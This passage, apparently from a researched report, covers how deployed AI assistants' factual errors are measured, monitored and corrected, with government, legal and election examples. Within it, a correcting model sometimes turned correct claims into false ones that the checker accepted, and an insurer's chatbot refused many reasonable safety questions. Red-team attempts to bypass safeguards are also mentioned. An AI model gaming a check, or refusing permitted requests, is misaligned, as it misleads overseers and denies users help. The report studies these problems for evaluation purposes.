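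Adding more defences does not always help. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) tested defences against made-up content in rewritten CVs. The system produced 62 detected errors without defences, none with an instruction to keep to the original CV, and three with the full set of defences. These results came from one small model at one setting, and the instruction did not work as well in further tests.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a combined system. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model split each answer into claims and checked them against passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claims that failed. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four search methods, producing 1,920 final answers.

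They then audited all 606 claims that failed the first check and found that only 284 (47%) were genuine errors. With any one search method, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Repeating a check can therefore help when it misses different errors from run to run, although the known errors include only those that at least one run flagged.

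Automatic correction also introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in final answers. When the checker wrongly rejected a correct claim, GPT-5.4 sometimes changed it to a false one that the checker accepted. The same could happen in the CIBC framework, because it repeats the original check to test whether a fix has worked.

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure counts only errors the checker still flagged. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That is about 450 errors, or nearly one for every four answers. An office that audits only flagged answers could underestimate its error rate in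 the same way.

The study also suggests sending a person the answers on which two models disagree. The researchers had GPT-5.4 recheck a sample of accepted claims, this time with the guideline passages. Three of the 11 claims on which it disagreed with the smaller model were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 on which they agreed (2.2%). Eleven claims are too few for a precise estimate, but even the low end of the confidence interval, 9.7%, is well above the 2.7% error rate at which the invented office would pay for a review.

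## Monitoring accuracy after release

A test before release measures a system's accuracy on particular questions, with particular documents and one version of the model. The invented office found an error rate of 4% in such a test and based its thresholds on that figure. Monitoring means measuring accuracy repeatedly after release, which lets the office check whether the error rate is still 4%.

### Why accuracy changes

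Users may start asking different questions. In the office's tests, the assistant made no errors about opening hours but gave wrong answers to 34% of questions about whether a particular person qualifies for a benefit. Suppose a new benefit raises the number of these harder questions from 500 to 1,500 a day, while questions about opening hours fall by 1,000. Wrong answers rise from 400 to 740 a day, even though the assistant is as accurate on each kind of question as before.

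Facts can also change after a model is released. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) gives an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Google's AI overview gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online, but since 1 February 2026 the fees for incorporating a company have been £124 by post and £100 online. According to a transparency record published in October 2025 by DSIT, Britain's technology department, GOV.UK Chat's search index receives each page whenever a department publishes or edits it. This keeps the index up to date with the website, but the index will still contain any errors that nobody has corrected on the site.

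Developers also update their models. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that a hospital may not know when a vendor has changed a model. A deployer can ask for a dated version, as GOV.UK Chat did with Claude Sonnet 4, but will eventually have to move to a newer one. The move can affect speed as well as accuracy. The Government Digital Service found that the latest models were more powerful but slower, and its pilot users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer.

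The office can tell these causes apart by asking the assistant the same 300 questions every week and grading a sample of live answers. If answers to the fixed questions get worse, something in the system has probably changed. If only the live answers get worse, residents are probably asking different questions. Clerks have to update the answer key whenever a rule changes, or correct answers will be marked wrong. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest recording how long each query takes and how much text it uses, since a sudden change in either may mean the model is behaving differently.

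### A weekly monitoring cycle

The office's cycle might work as follows, again with invented figures.

1. Managers choose the metrics: the share of answers that are wrong, the share that leave out something necessary, and the share of questions answered, each by category.
2. A judge model checks all 70,000 of the week's answers and flags 8% of them. Software then picks 100 flagged and 200 unflagged answers at random.
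3. Clerks grade these 300 answers against the current rules, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find 40 errors among the flagged answers and two among the unflagged ones.
4. The office estimates the overall error rate and compares it with limits that managers set in advance.
5. If the rate exceeds a limit, staff investigate the cause, restrict the assistant to fewer subjects, or switch it off.

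The Government Digital Service judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria, including answer rate and consistency, and aims for each change to improve at least one without harming the others.

The estimate in step 4 weights each group by its share of traffic, as in the office's earlier test by category. The flagged group makes up 8% of traffic and has a 40% error rate, while the other 92% has a 1% error rate, so the estimate is 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 1%, or about 4.1%. The two errors in the unflagged group correspond to about 92 wrong answers a day that the judge missed. Grading both groups also narrows the margin of error to about 1.4 percentage points either way, compared with 2.2 for 300 answers drawn from all traffic.

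Limits on the weekly error rate need to allow for chance variation. If the true rate stays at 4%, a limit of 5% will produce a false alarm in about four weeks a year. A limit of 6% will almost never produce one, but if the true rate rises to 6%, there is only an even chance of detecting the rise in any one week. The office could therefore investigate at 5% and restrict the assistant at 6%. If it finds even one dangerous answer, such as one telling residents that an existing benefit has ended, it should act without waiting for the weekly rate.

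Kellogg and colleagues stress that, besides detecting a decline in accuracy, an organisation must decide who is accountable for diagnosing it. Changing the instructions or documents may fix the problem, so the organisation should check them before replacing the model.

*Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden's framework for banks and insurers, warns that people who watch for rare failures become desensitised and seldom spot them. It proposes giving a judge model a list of statements that should be true of every acceptable message. The judge compares sampled messages with the list, archives those that comply and sends questionable ones to a person. This makes better use of people's attention, but someone still has to sample the archive, because any failures the judge misses end up there.

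### Why complaints undercount errors

Most people who receive a wrong answer don't know that it is wrong, and most of those who find out don't report it. If one in ten of the office's 400 daily errors is discovered and one in ten of those leads to a complaint, the office receives four complaints a day. That number would rise to eight if errors doubled, but it could also rise to eight if the feedback button were made more visible.

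Requests for feedback get few responses. In the Government Digital Service's first pilot of GOV.UK Chat, 10,136 people used the service and the team analysed 576 survey responses. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report a workshop participant's view that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

Complaints also give a skewed picture of which errors occur. A resident wrongly told that they qualify for a benefit finds out when the office rejects the claim, but one wrongly told that they don't qualify may never apply and so never discover the mistake.

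Complaints are still useful for finding uncommon faults. If a fault affects five answers a day, a random sample of 300 answers a week has only about a one in seven chance of including any of them. One well-described complaint could be enough for the office to find the fault.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge model's flagged rate is not the error rate, because the judge misses some wrong answers and flags some right ones. If its sensitivity and specificity are known, then

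flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, counting right answers instead of wrong ones. The office's judge flags 8% of answers and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so the true error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75, or 4%, half the flagged rate.

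When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the actual specificity is 97%, the same 8% implies a true error rate of 6.5%, but if it is 93%, the true rate is only 1.4%. The office therefore needs to grade many answers by hand to estimate the specificity precisely.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 hand-graded answers narrow the confidence interval to ten percentage points. An interval that wide may be enough to compare two weak systems, but not to monitor a 4% error rate. By their variance formula, if the office graded 200 answers, half of them right and half wrong, its estimate would range from zero to about 9.5%, however many more answers the judge checked. If clerks graded a random sample of the same size, counting the errors they found would give a margin only about two-thirds as wide as using their grades to calibrate the judge. Calibration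 is more useful when errors are common or the judge is very accurate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way with each. The office should therefore recalibrate the judge after a model update.

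A new kind of error can make the corrected rate wrong even if the model stays the same. Suppose a fee changes, nobody updates the page, and 400 answers a day that used to be right become wrong. A judge that compares answers with the page will treat them as right and flag only 5% of them, as it did before. The flagged rate stays at 8% and the corrected rate at 4%, but the true error rate has doubled to 8%. Clerks who grade answers against the current rules would catch the new errors.

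*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a judge whose flagged rate was useless. The judge was the automatic quality gate for an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. It flagged none of 100 simulated conversations, but people found 23 distinct defects in them, such as problems with confirming an order. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags. With the office's figures, the formula would give an impossible −6.7%.

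In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug, but the notes had no effect because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The judge also had no scoring category for errors in tracking an order, and filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". A deployer can look for such faults in its monitoring by planting known errors and checking whether they raise an alarm.

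The correction also assumes that human grades are correct. When two people independently checked 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and both flagged eight of the same conversations. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one person had missed, so an error rate based on a single grader may be too low.

### How sample size limits what monitoring can detect

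The fewer answers the office grades, the larger a change in the error rate must be for the office to distinguish it from chance. The table shows the rise that the office would detect four times out of five by comparing random samples that clerks grade before and after the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It assumes a starting error rate of 4% and five minutes of grading per answer.

| Answers graded in each sample | Error rate that the office would probably notice | Extra wrong answers a day by then | Clerks' time per sample |
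|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.8% | 580 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 280 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 5.5% | 150 | 250 hours |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 80 | 833 hours |

With 300 answers in each sample, the error rate could more than double before the office was likely to notice. Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. A change within a single category must be larger to be noticed, because only some of the 300 answers belong to that category. The office can detect smaller changes by combining several weeks of samples, though this delays the warning, or by grading flagged and unflagged answers separately as described above.

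A judge model that checks every answer can reveal a rise in errors sooner. If the true error rate rises from 4% to 5%, the share of answers it flags rises from 8% to 8.75%. With 70,000 answers a week, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than 0.3 percentage points, so the rise would be clear within a week. The office can use the judge to detect such a rise without knowing the exact error rate, and then have clerks find the cause. But the clerks' sample is still necessary because the judge cannot recognise some errors, such as those from outdated pages.

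### What practitioners still lack

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues on the difficulties people face when monitoring AI systems. NIST staff held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal officials, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 people from companies, universities and other organisations. They also reviewed 87 papers and sorted monitoring into six categories.

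| Category | What it asks | Example at the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Weekly error rate |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times at busy hours |
| Human factors | Are its outputs clear and of high quality for the people using it? | Share of residents who open the linked page |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to make it ignore its instructions |
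| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether staff delete logs on time |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Changes in who claims benefits |

Inaccurate outputs fall mainly under functionality, where participants seemed more concerned about how to measure than what to measure. They had no reliable correct answers to compare outputs with and no agreed baselines for judging a decline.

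More generally, participants complained about a lack of standards. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Standard tools are hard to build because the right metrics depend on how the model is used. The office can count wrong fees, but a hospital that summarises patients' records needs to count omissions.

The report also describes information sharing as immature. A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless deployers pass on what they see, while a deployer has little insight into the model. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and organisations have little reason to publicise their failures. If an update makes a model worse at reading tables, each deployer may have to discover this on its own.

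Participants also did not agree on who should monitor. They asked who is responsible for fixing an incident, who can act on a finding, and how to avoid burdening users. In the office's case, only the office can grade answers about its own fees, while the developer is better placed to notice a fault that affects many customers.

NIST AI 800-4 records what practitioners said and wrote. It does not test any method or recommend how often to monitor, and its literature review ended in June 2025. It is good evidence that organisations found monitoring difficult, but weaker evidence of how common each difficulty is, because the participants were not a representative sample.

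### Monitoring abilities across several uses

Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals monitor a model's abilities instead of each task separately. Older medical AI systems learned one task, such as predicting sepsis, from a defined group of patients, so hospitals expected them to get worse as patients changed. A language model was not trained for any one hospital task, and the same ability may serve many tasks, such as summarising a hospital stay, drafting notes from a consultation and writing discharge instructions.

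Under a scheme called capability-based monitoring, a hospital groups its uses of language models by the capability they rely on, such as summarisation, translation or information extraction. It tracks measures such as factual accuracy, differences between patient groups, and how much staff edit the output. Judge models screen outputs frequently and at low cost, and people review the flagged cases.

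In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model for three summarising tasks and receives a few reports of missing information for each. The reports for any one task are too few to reveal a pattern, but together they show that the model omits information when its input exceeds a certain length. The hospital shortens the inputs, which solves the problem for all three tasks.

Combining results across tasks makes a shared rise in errors easier to detect. Suppose the error rate in each of three tasks rises from 4% to 7%, and staff grade 300 outputs per task before and after. They would detect the rise about one time in three from a single task, but about four times in five from all three combined. Combining tasks can also hide a problem. If the error rate rises to 10% in one task and stays at 4% in the others, the combined rate is only 6%. Staff would detect that rise about half the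 time, compared with more than four times in five if they looked at the affected task separately. A hospital should therefore examine the results both by task and combined.

The proposal has other limits, many of which Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has a complete list of abilities or agreed thresholds for action, and the judge models themselves need to be checked. High-risk uses, such as recommending treatment without human review, still need their own monitoring. One fix may not suit every task that relies on the same ability, and staff may use models privately without telling the hospital. The paper contains no trial, so it is not yet known whether the scheme detects more errors than monitoring by task.

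The same idea could help organisations that use the same model to pool their findings. Kellogg and colleagues suggest doing this without sharing patient data, provided that the organisations record their use of models in a standard way.

### Two British government services

The GOV.UK Chat team has published more about the tool's testing than about its accuracy in live use. Staff graded 1,084 answers by hand in the first pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the second. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release on 26 March 2026, and that the tool showed "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot. It gives no new accuracy figure, error margin or breakdown by subject.

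A breakdown by topic would be useful, because demand was strongest for tax, driving and benefits. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tried the service on common tax questions in May 2026 and found some results encouraging but others limited.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide claims. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that 9% of the summaries in a pilot were inaccurate or incomplete, and that the Home Office removed them. All asylum caseworkers received the tool in April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that specialists later checked a sample of 203 live summaries and 45 failed.

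The failure rate was 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 28% if the sample was random. The difference from the pilot is too large to be explained by chance, but the tool may not have become worse. The Home Office specialists who marked the summaries may have applied a stricter standard than the one used in the pilot, and the Home Office has not published their marking form.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns for the Home Office to suspend the tool, criticises the department for checking only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The number checked matters much more than the share for measuring the error rate. A sample of 203 summaries is large enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to compare, say, claimants from different countries. Sampling also leaves faults in the unchecked summaries uncorrected, so action on the tool itself is needed when 22%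 fail.

Complaints are unlikely to fill the gap. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary. Caseworkers can report problems with the Home Office's AI tools to a special inbox, according to a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). But to notice an omission, they have to check the interview record, which the summary is meant to save them from reading in full. The Home Office says caseworkers make all the decisions, it monitors the tools regularly, and it will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

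### Privacy, cost and fallback plans

Monitoring requires somebody to keep and read what users wrote. GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, and only authorised team members can see them. Software rejects questions that contain common forms of personal data, such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. A sentence about a child's illness is harder to detect because it has no standard format. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* explains that a code from the user's sign-in links their questions into a conversation history. This history helps a grader understand a follow-up question but also reveals more about the person who asked it. The office can limit the intrusion by removing names before grading, showing clerks only the 300 sampled answers, and deleting the rest on a fixed date.

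Grading 300 answers a week takes 25 hours and, at the $2 per review assumed earlier, costs $600, plus the cost of running the judge. If each error costs $100, a rise of one percentage point in the error rate costs $10,000 a day, so the grading pays for itself if it shortens such a rise by a couple of hours a week on average. Monitoring is harder to justify for a small service. A service that gives 100 answers a day has far fewer errors to prevent, but needs almost as large a sample to measure its error rate with the same precision.

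A limit that requires switching off the assistant is credible only if something can replace the assistant. Breeden recommends that banks and insurers decide in advance when to disconnect a system and have a replacement ready at short notice. Any people who would take over must be trained and available, and a replacement model should already be running and monitored alongside the original.

The office could not replace the assistant entirely with staff, because answering 10,000 enquiries at five minutes each would take about 120 clerks working seven-hour days. Six clerks could answer the 500 questions about whether a particular person qualifies. For the rest, the office could show residents a list of relevant guidance pages instead of a written answer.

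The right fallback also depends on the fault. Returning to the previous model helps after a bad update, if the developer still offers that version, but it won't correct an outdated fee that both models repeat. Staff can also lose the ability to take over. Kellogg and colleagues warn that health workers who rely on a model may lose their own skills, making the model hard to withdraw, and suggest that they regularly practise important tasks without it. The office's clerks could do the same by answering some enquiries without the assistant each week, which would also provide new reference answers for grading it.

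## What independent testers, professional bodies and standards setters can do

The invented office can measure its own assistant's accuracy, but it cannot tell whether a rival product would do better on the same enquiries unless it tests that product too. It also cannot easily learn of faults that other deployers have already found in the same model. It can require its own clerks to check AI drafts, but not the advisers who write to it on residents' behalf. Outside bodies can run comparable tests, collect reports of failures and set checking rules that apply to everyone. Most of this work reveals errors and reduces them only if somebody acts on the findings. There is little evidence so far of how often that happens.

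### The same questions every day for ten weeks

A tester who asks a chatbot each question only once cannot see how often its answers change. Full Fact, an independent British fact-checking charity, therefore put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results from this public benchmark, in which the charity scores answers on five criteria.

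| Criterion | What the graders look for | A failure by the office's assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | True claims that reflect the evidence | Gives a fee that never existed |
| Transparency | Good sources, stated uncertainty, fact kept apart from opinion | Gives a doubtful deadline as certain, without a source |
| Timeliness | Current information, and a warning when it may be stale | Gives last year's fee |
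| Consistency | Materially the same answer over time and in different wordings | £60 on Sunday, £66 on Monday |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, no spreading of misinformation | Repeats a rumour about who gets housing first |

Credit for stating uncertainty sets this benchmark apart from most of the tests that developers use, which reward guessing.

Full Fact's staff graded chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on topics ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Full Fact found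 a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Repeating questions daily helps testers catch unstable answers, which a single test can easily miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on ten days out of 70, a tester who asks once has an 86% chance of seeing a right answer. Asking 22 questions on 70 days produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but those answers still cover only 22 questions. The benchmark can show that a chatbot is unreliable on a subject, but it is a poor guide to the chatbot's error rate on everything people ask.

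The first report also cannot show whether public scoring makes chatbots more accurate, because it provides only a baseline. Full Fact plans further reports over the following year. An earlier trial gives some reason to doubt that scoring will help. In August, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after its journalists had written about them, so publishing a correction does not reliably correct chatbots' answers.

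Full Fact publishes its questions and its model answers, so anyone can check the grading, but a developer can also fix those 22 answers without fixing any others. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private for this reason. Full Fact could get a similar safeguard by adding new questions in each round and comparing scores on the old and new ones.

### Election rules in ten US states

Election rules are a hard test for chatbots because they differ from place to place and change often. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models on these rules in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask and five built on false or misleading claims. They put every question to each model in English and in Spanish, with web search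 switched on, and collected 2,400 answers.

Before grading the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled a complete answer to each from official sources. A language model then looked for possible errors, and seven analysts graded the answers by hand. They marked an answer incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it might have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away.

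In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November 2026, a day late.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Change in Spanish, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | −7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than −20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | −14 |
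| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than −20 |
| Muse Spark | 61% | More than −20 |

Nearly two-thirds of the overall decline in Spanish came from omissions. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so a reader had no obvious sign that a deadline or an exception was missing.

Testing several models together also helps to find the cause of an error. Arizona voters can confirm their identity if officials cannot match the signature on their postal ballot. For 2026 they have five calendar days after the election to do so, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days at least once. No model got more than 70% of the Arizona questions right, while scores in Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%. When nearly all the models make the same mistake, the current rule is probably hard to find online, which no developer can fix alone. But if one model does well where another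 does badly, the weaker model's developer has room to improve it using existing sources. A deployer that tests only its own system cannot tell which of these problems it has.

The study also gives a reason to distrust tests that ask about one rule at a time. Utah's postal ballots have a field for four digits from an identity document, but in 2026 a ballot without them can still count, because officials can check the signature instead. Of the models' 12 answers to direct questions about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature check. A voter who has never heard of the rule will ask a broader question about postal voting. Of 36 answers to broader questions, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check.

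The models handled the loaded questions much better, rejecting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. However, a language model graded these answers, and people checked only 5% of the grades. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the models draw on extensive news coverage of these controversies. The models did less well on claims that are harder to refute with a particular fact, such as claims about collecting other people's ballots.

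These percentages are not national estimates. The researchers chose states with recent changes and disputes, where errors are more likely, and asked each model each question only once. They also used developer interfaces to access five of the models, so voters using the ordinary apps may have received different answers.

De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that election officials clear outdated pages and documents from their websites, and that developers give officials a channel for reporting errors. Both recommendations are sensible given the Arizona result, but the study tested neither. In an inexpensive follow-up, the researchers could pick half of the errors at random, report those to the officials and developers concerned, and then ask the models all the questions again. If the reported errors disappeared faster than the others, the researchers could attribute the difference to the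 reporting.

### Why similar tests disagree

Published figures for chatbots' accuracy on elections differed in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots. That is three times the share that de la Fuente and colleagues marked outdated or wrong. In States United's *AI and Elections*, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9% of queries about elections for governor.

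These three results are compatible because the testers asked different questions, and a list of candidates in a crowded race is easier to get wrong than the date of an election. But a public body choosing a model can't use them to compare products, because it can't tell how much of the variation comes from the tests.

Products can also change while a test is running. Around 2 February 2026, partway through States United's work, Google's AI replaced its written summaries with lists of links. A list of links contains no summary to mark right or wrong, so fewer errors after that date would not have meant that the summaries had improved.

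Testers can reduce these problems by agreeing on a core set of questions, grading rules and settings, and by recording the product version and date for each answer. The broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study shared a core set of questions, but the improvement they saw on the BBC's questions may be due more to newer models than to publicity about earlier failures.

### Testing one deployed application from outside

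Public tests cover general chatbots and would not include the invented office's assistant, so the office would have to hire a tester. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, tried this arrangement in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025 and paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. The ground rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required an outside firm to test an application that was live or about to go live, and to test the whole application as well as the model inside it.

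One deployer, a multinational insurer, has a chatbot on its public website that gives road safety advice based on a public document of about 200 pages. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot*, the testing firm Verify-AI tested the chatbot with three sets of questions.

| Test | Questions | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions that a language model wrote from the chatbot's own document | 10,000 |
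| Stress test | Questions about safe driving that the document may not cover | 100,000 |
| Attack | Attempts to draw out harmful content or get round the safeguards | 50,000 |

A judge model compared the meaning of each benchmark answer with the text of the document, while simpler software checked whether the citation was correct. People also graded some answers so Verify-AI could see how far to trust the judge model.

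Verify-AI saw only the chatbot's final answers. The insurer did not disclose which model it used, how that model had been trained or what safeguards it had added, and the testers could not see which passages the search had found. They called this a "no-box" test, because even a "black box" test usually gives access to the probabilities behind an answer. Hallucinations were frequent but hard to verify. When the chatbot made a claim that its document did not support, the testers could not tell whether the search had missed the right passage or the model had failed to use it, problems that the insurer would have to fix in different ways.

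Many of the answers that lowered the accuracy score were refusals, often of reasonable questions about safety. Someone who saw only the score might have tightened the safeguards and made the chatbot refuse even more.

The work took the testers about 38 hours and the insurer's staff about eight, and fees for commercial models cost less than £1,000. The invented office's clerks spend 25 hours on grading every week, so a yearly test like this would add little to its costs. But the published account gives no error rate, so other insurers cannot compare their chatbots with this one.

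More access does not guarantee a more realistic test. AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* describes how LatticeFlow AI tested a wealth manager's research assistant from inside the company's secure systems. LatticeFlow could read the model's probabilities and check whether confident answers were right. It also ran the same tests with a few relevant documents and then with the full collection, to see whether errors increased when the assistant had more to search. But for privacy reasons, it used its own data instead of the company's real prompts and documents. Much of the testing therefore assessed the general model, although the pilot had aimed to assess more than that. LatticeFlow also found that public benchmarks often had serious flaws, which it had to correct before using them.

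The invented office could avoid both difficulties by giving a tester, in confidence, the model version and the passages retrieved for each test question. Its guidance pages are public, so this would reveal little sensitive information.

Neither case study describes a second test after repairs. The wealth manager added details about each document and its validity so that staff could check answers more easily, but the published case does not measure the effect on errors. AI Verify Foundation hoped that the pilot would help a market for outside testing develop, and some participants asked for common standards and an accreditation scheme. One of their aims, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, was for two testers examining the same system to reach the same result. Until they do, a deployer can choose the firm whose method gives the best score.

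Accreditation would also have to cover the people who do the testing. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board, the pilot showed that human experts were essential from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The pilot also led to a voluntary starter kit for businesses, which may help smaller deployers ask a testing firm the right questions.

### Sharing reports of failures

An incident report records a particular failure so that others can look for it. These reports are most useful when many organisations depend on the same model. NIST calls this dependence an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that it can make many systems fail together.

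Suppose ten offices the size of the invented one use the same model, and an update introduces a fault that affects five answers a day at each office. One office's weekly sample of 300 answers has about a 14% chance of including an affected answer, but the chance that at least one of the ten offices finds one is about 78%. The other nine benefit only if that office reports the fault with enough detail to act on: the model version, the question, the passages supplied, the wrong answer, the right answer and, if known, the cause.

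NIST's workshops on monitoring found that privacy law and a reluctance to publicise mistakes limit the reporting of errors. Errors that nobody notices also go unreported.

When a lawyer or litigant cites a case that an AI system made up and the court notices, the judge may write about it, which puts the error on public record without anyone having to volunteer it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, collects these decisions in a public database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave an early total, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* gave a later one, and the AI vendor Vaquill gave the most recent.

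| Date of count | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous count (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 decisions, 1,492 come from the United States. About 90% of the first 712 dated from 2025, or fewer than two a day, so the pace in 2026 was far higher. It did not rise further between the two periods of 2026.

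This kind of count cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-written text and the list leaves out false citations that judges missed or chose not to write about. A rise in decisions may mean that more people are citing invented cases, or that judges and opponents have become better at spotting them. The database also covers only the courts, where opponents have a strong reason to look for mistakes. If a chatbot wrongly discourages a resident from claiming a benefit, there is no opponent to point out the error.

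Charlotin has built on the database to develop an automatic reference checker, and law firms can learn from the listed decisions which mistakes to look for. There are no figures yet for how many errors either use has prevented.

### Court rules and sanctions

Courts can require lawyers to check that the cases they cite exist, even without understanding why models invent them. In the earliest well-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a court in New York ruled in June 2023 after a lawyer had filed case law fabricated by ChatGPT. Courts have since begun to write the duty to check into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new rule in one US state under which people who file documents must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

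The rule works by giving someone a definite task and a reason to do it. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists in a minute or two with a legal database. Checking that the case supports the argument takes much longer. Someone has to read it, because research tools that answer from real cases still misstate them. A lawyer in a hurry may check only that the case exists.

Sanctions have not stopped invented citations, as the count shows, but that does not prove that sanctions have failed. Use of AI has grown since 2023, and there might have been many more invented citations without the threat of punishment.

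Of the firms whose lawyers were caught in 114 US cases, 90% were solo or small practices, according to an analysis by Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. Small firms may be overrepresented because they have fewer people to check a filing and less access to paid legal databases. They may also produce a large share of the filings in these courts, so the figure doesn't establish that their lawyers are more careless. If cost is the obstacle to checking, a free citation checker provided by the court could prevent more errors than a larger fine.

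The analysis left out people who represent themselves in court. A judge can sanction them, but a professional body has no authority over them, and they are the least likely to know that a convincing citation may be false.

A better test of these rules would check filings directly instead of relying on judges to notice errors. Researchers could randomly sample filings from courts with and without a verification rule, from before and after its introduction, and run the same citation checker on all of them. If the share of filings with invented cases fell further in courts with the rule, that would be evidence that the rule prevents such errors. Other professions could adopt this testing method before adopting a verification rule.

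### Voluntary standards

Professional bodies' rules bind their members, whereas most technical guidance on AI is optional. One example of optional guidance is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile for generative AI also known as AI 600-1. It accompanies a general framework that NIST released in January 2023, and gives organisations of any kind a common list of risks and actions to manage them. It calls hallucination "confabulation" and defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that departs from the user's prompt or other input, or that contradicts what the system said earlier. This makes it broader than the definition used by Farquhar and colleagues, which covers only arbitrary errors.

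NIST treats confabulation as a natural result of how these models work and sees the danger in how people act on it. For instance, a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. NIST says monitoring for confabulation may be especially important where a system informs consequential decisions, and that organisations can set priorities by how likely and how severe the harm would be. The invented office would therefore give answers about benefits priority over answers about opening hours. The profile's suggested actions mainly concern governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents.

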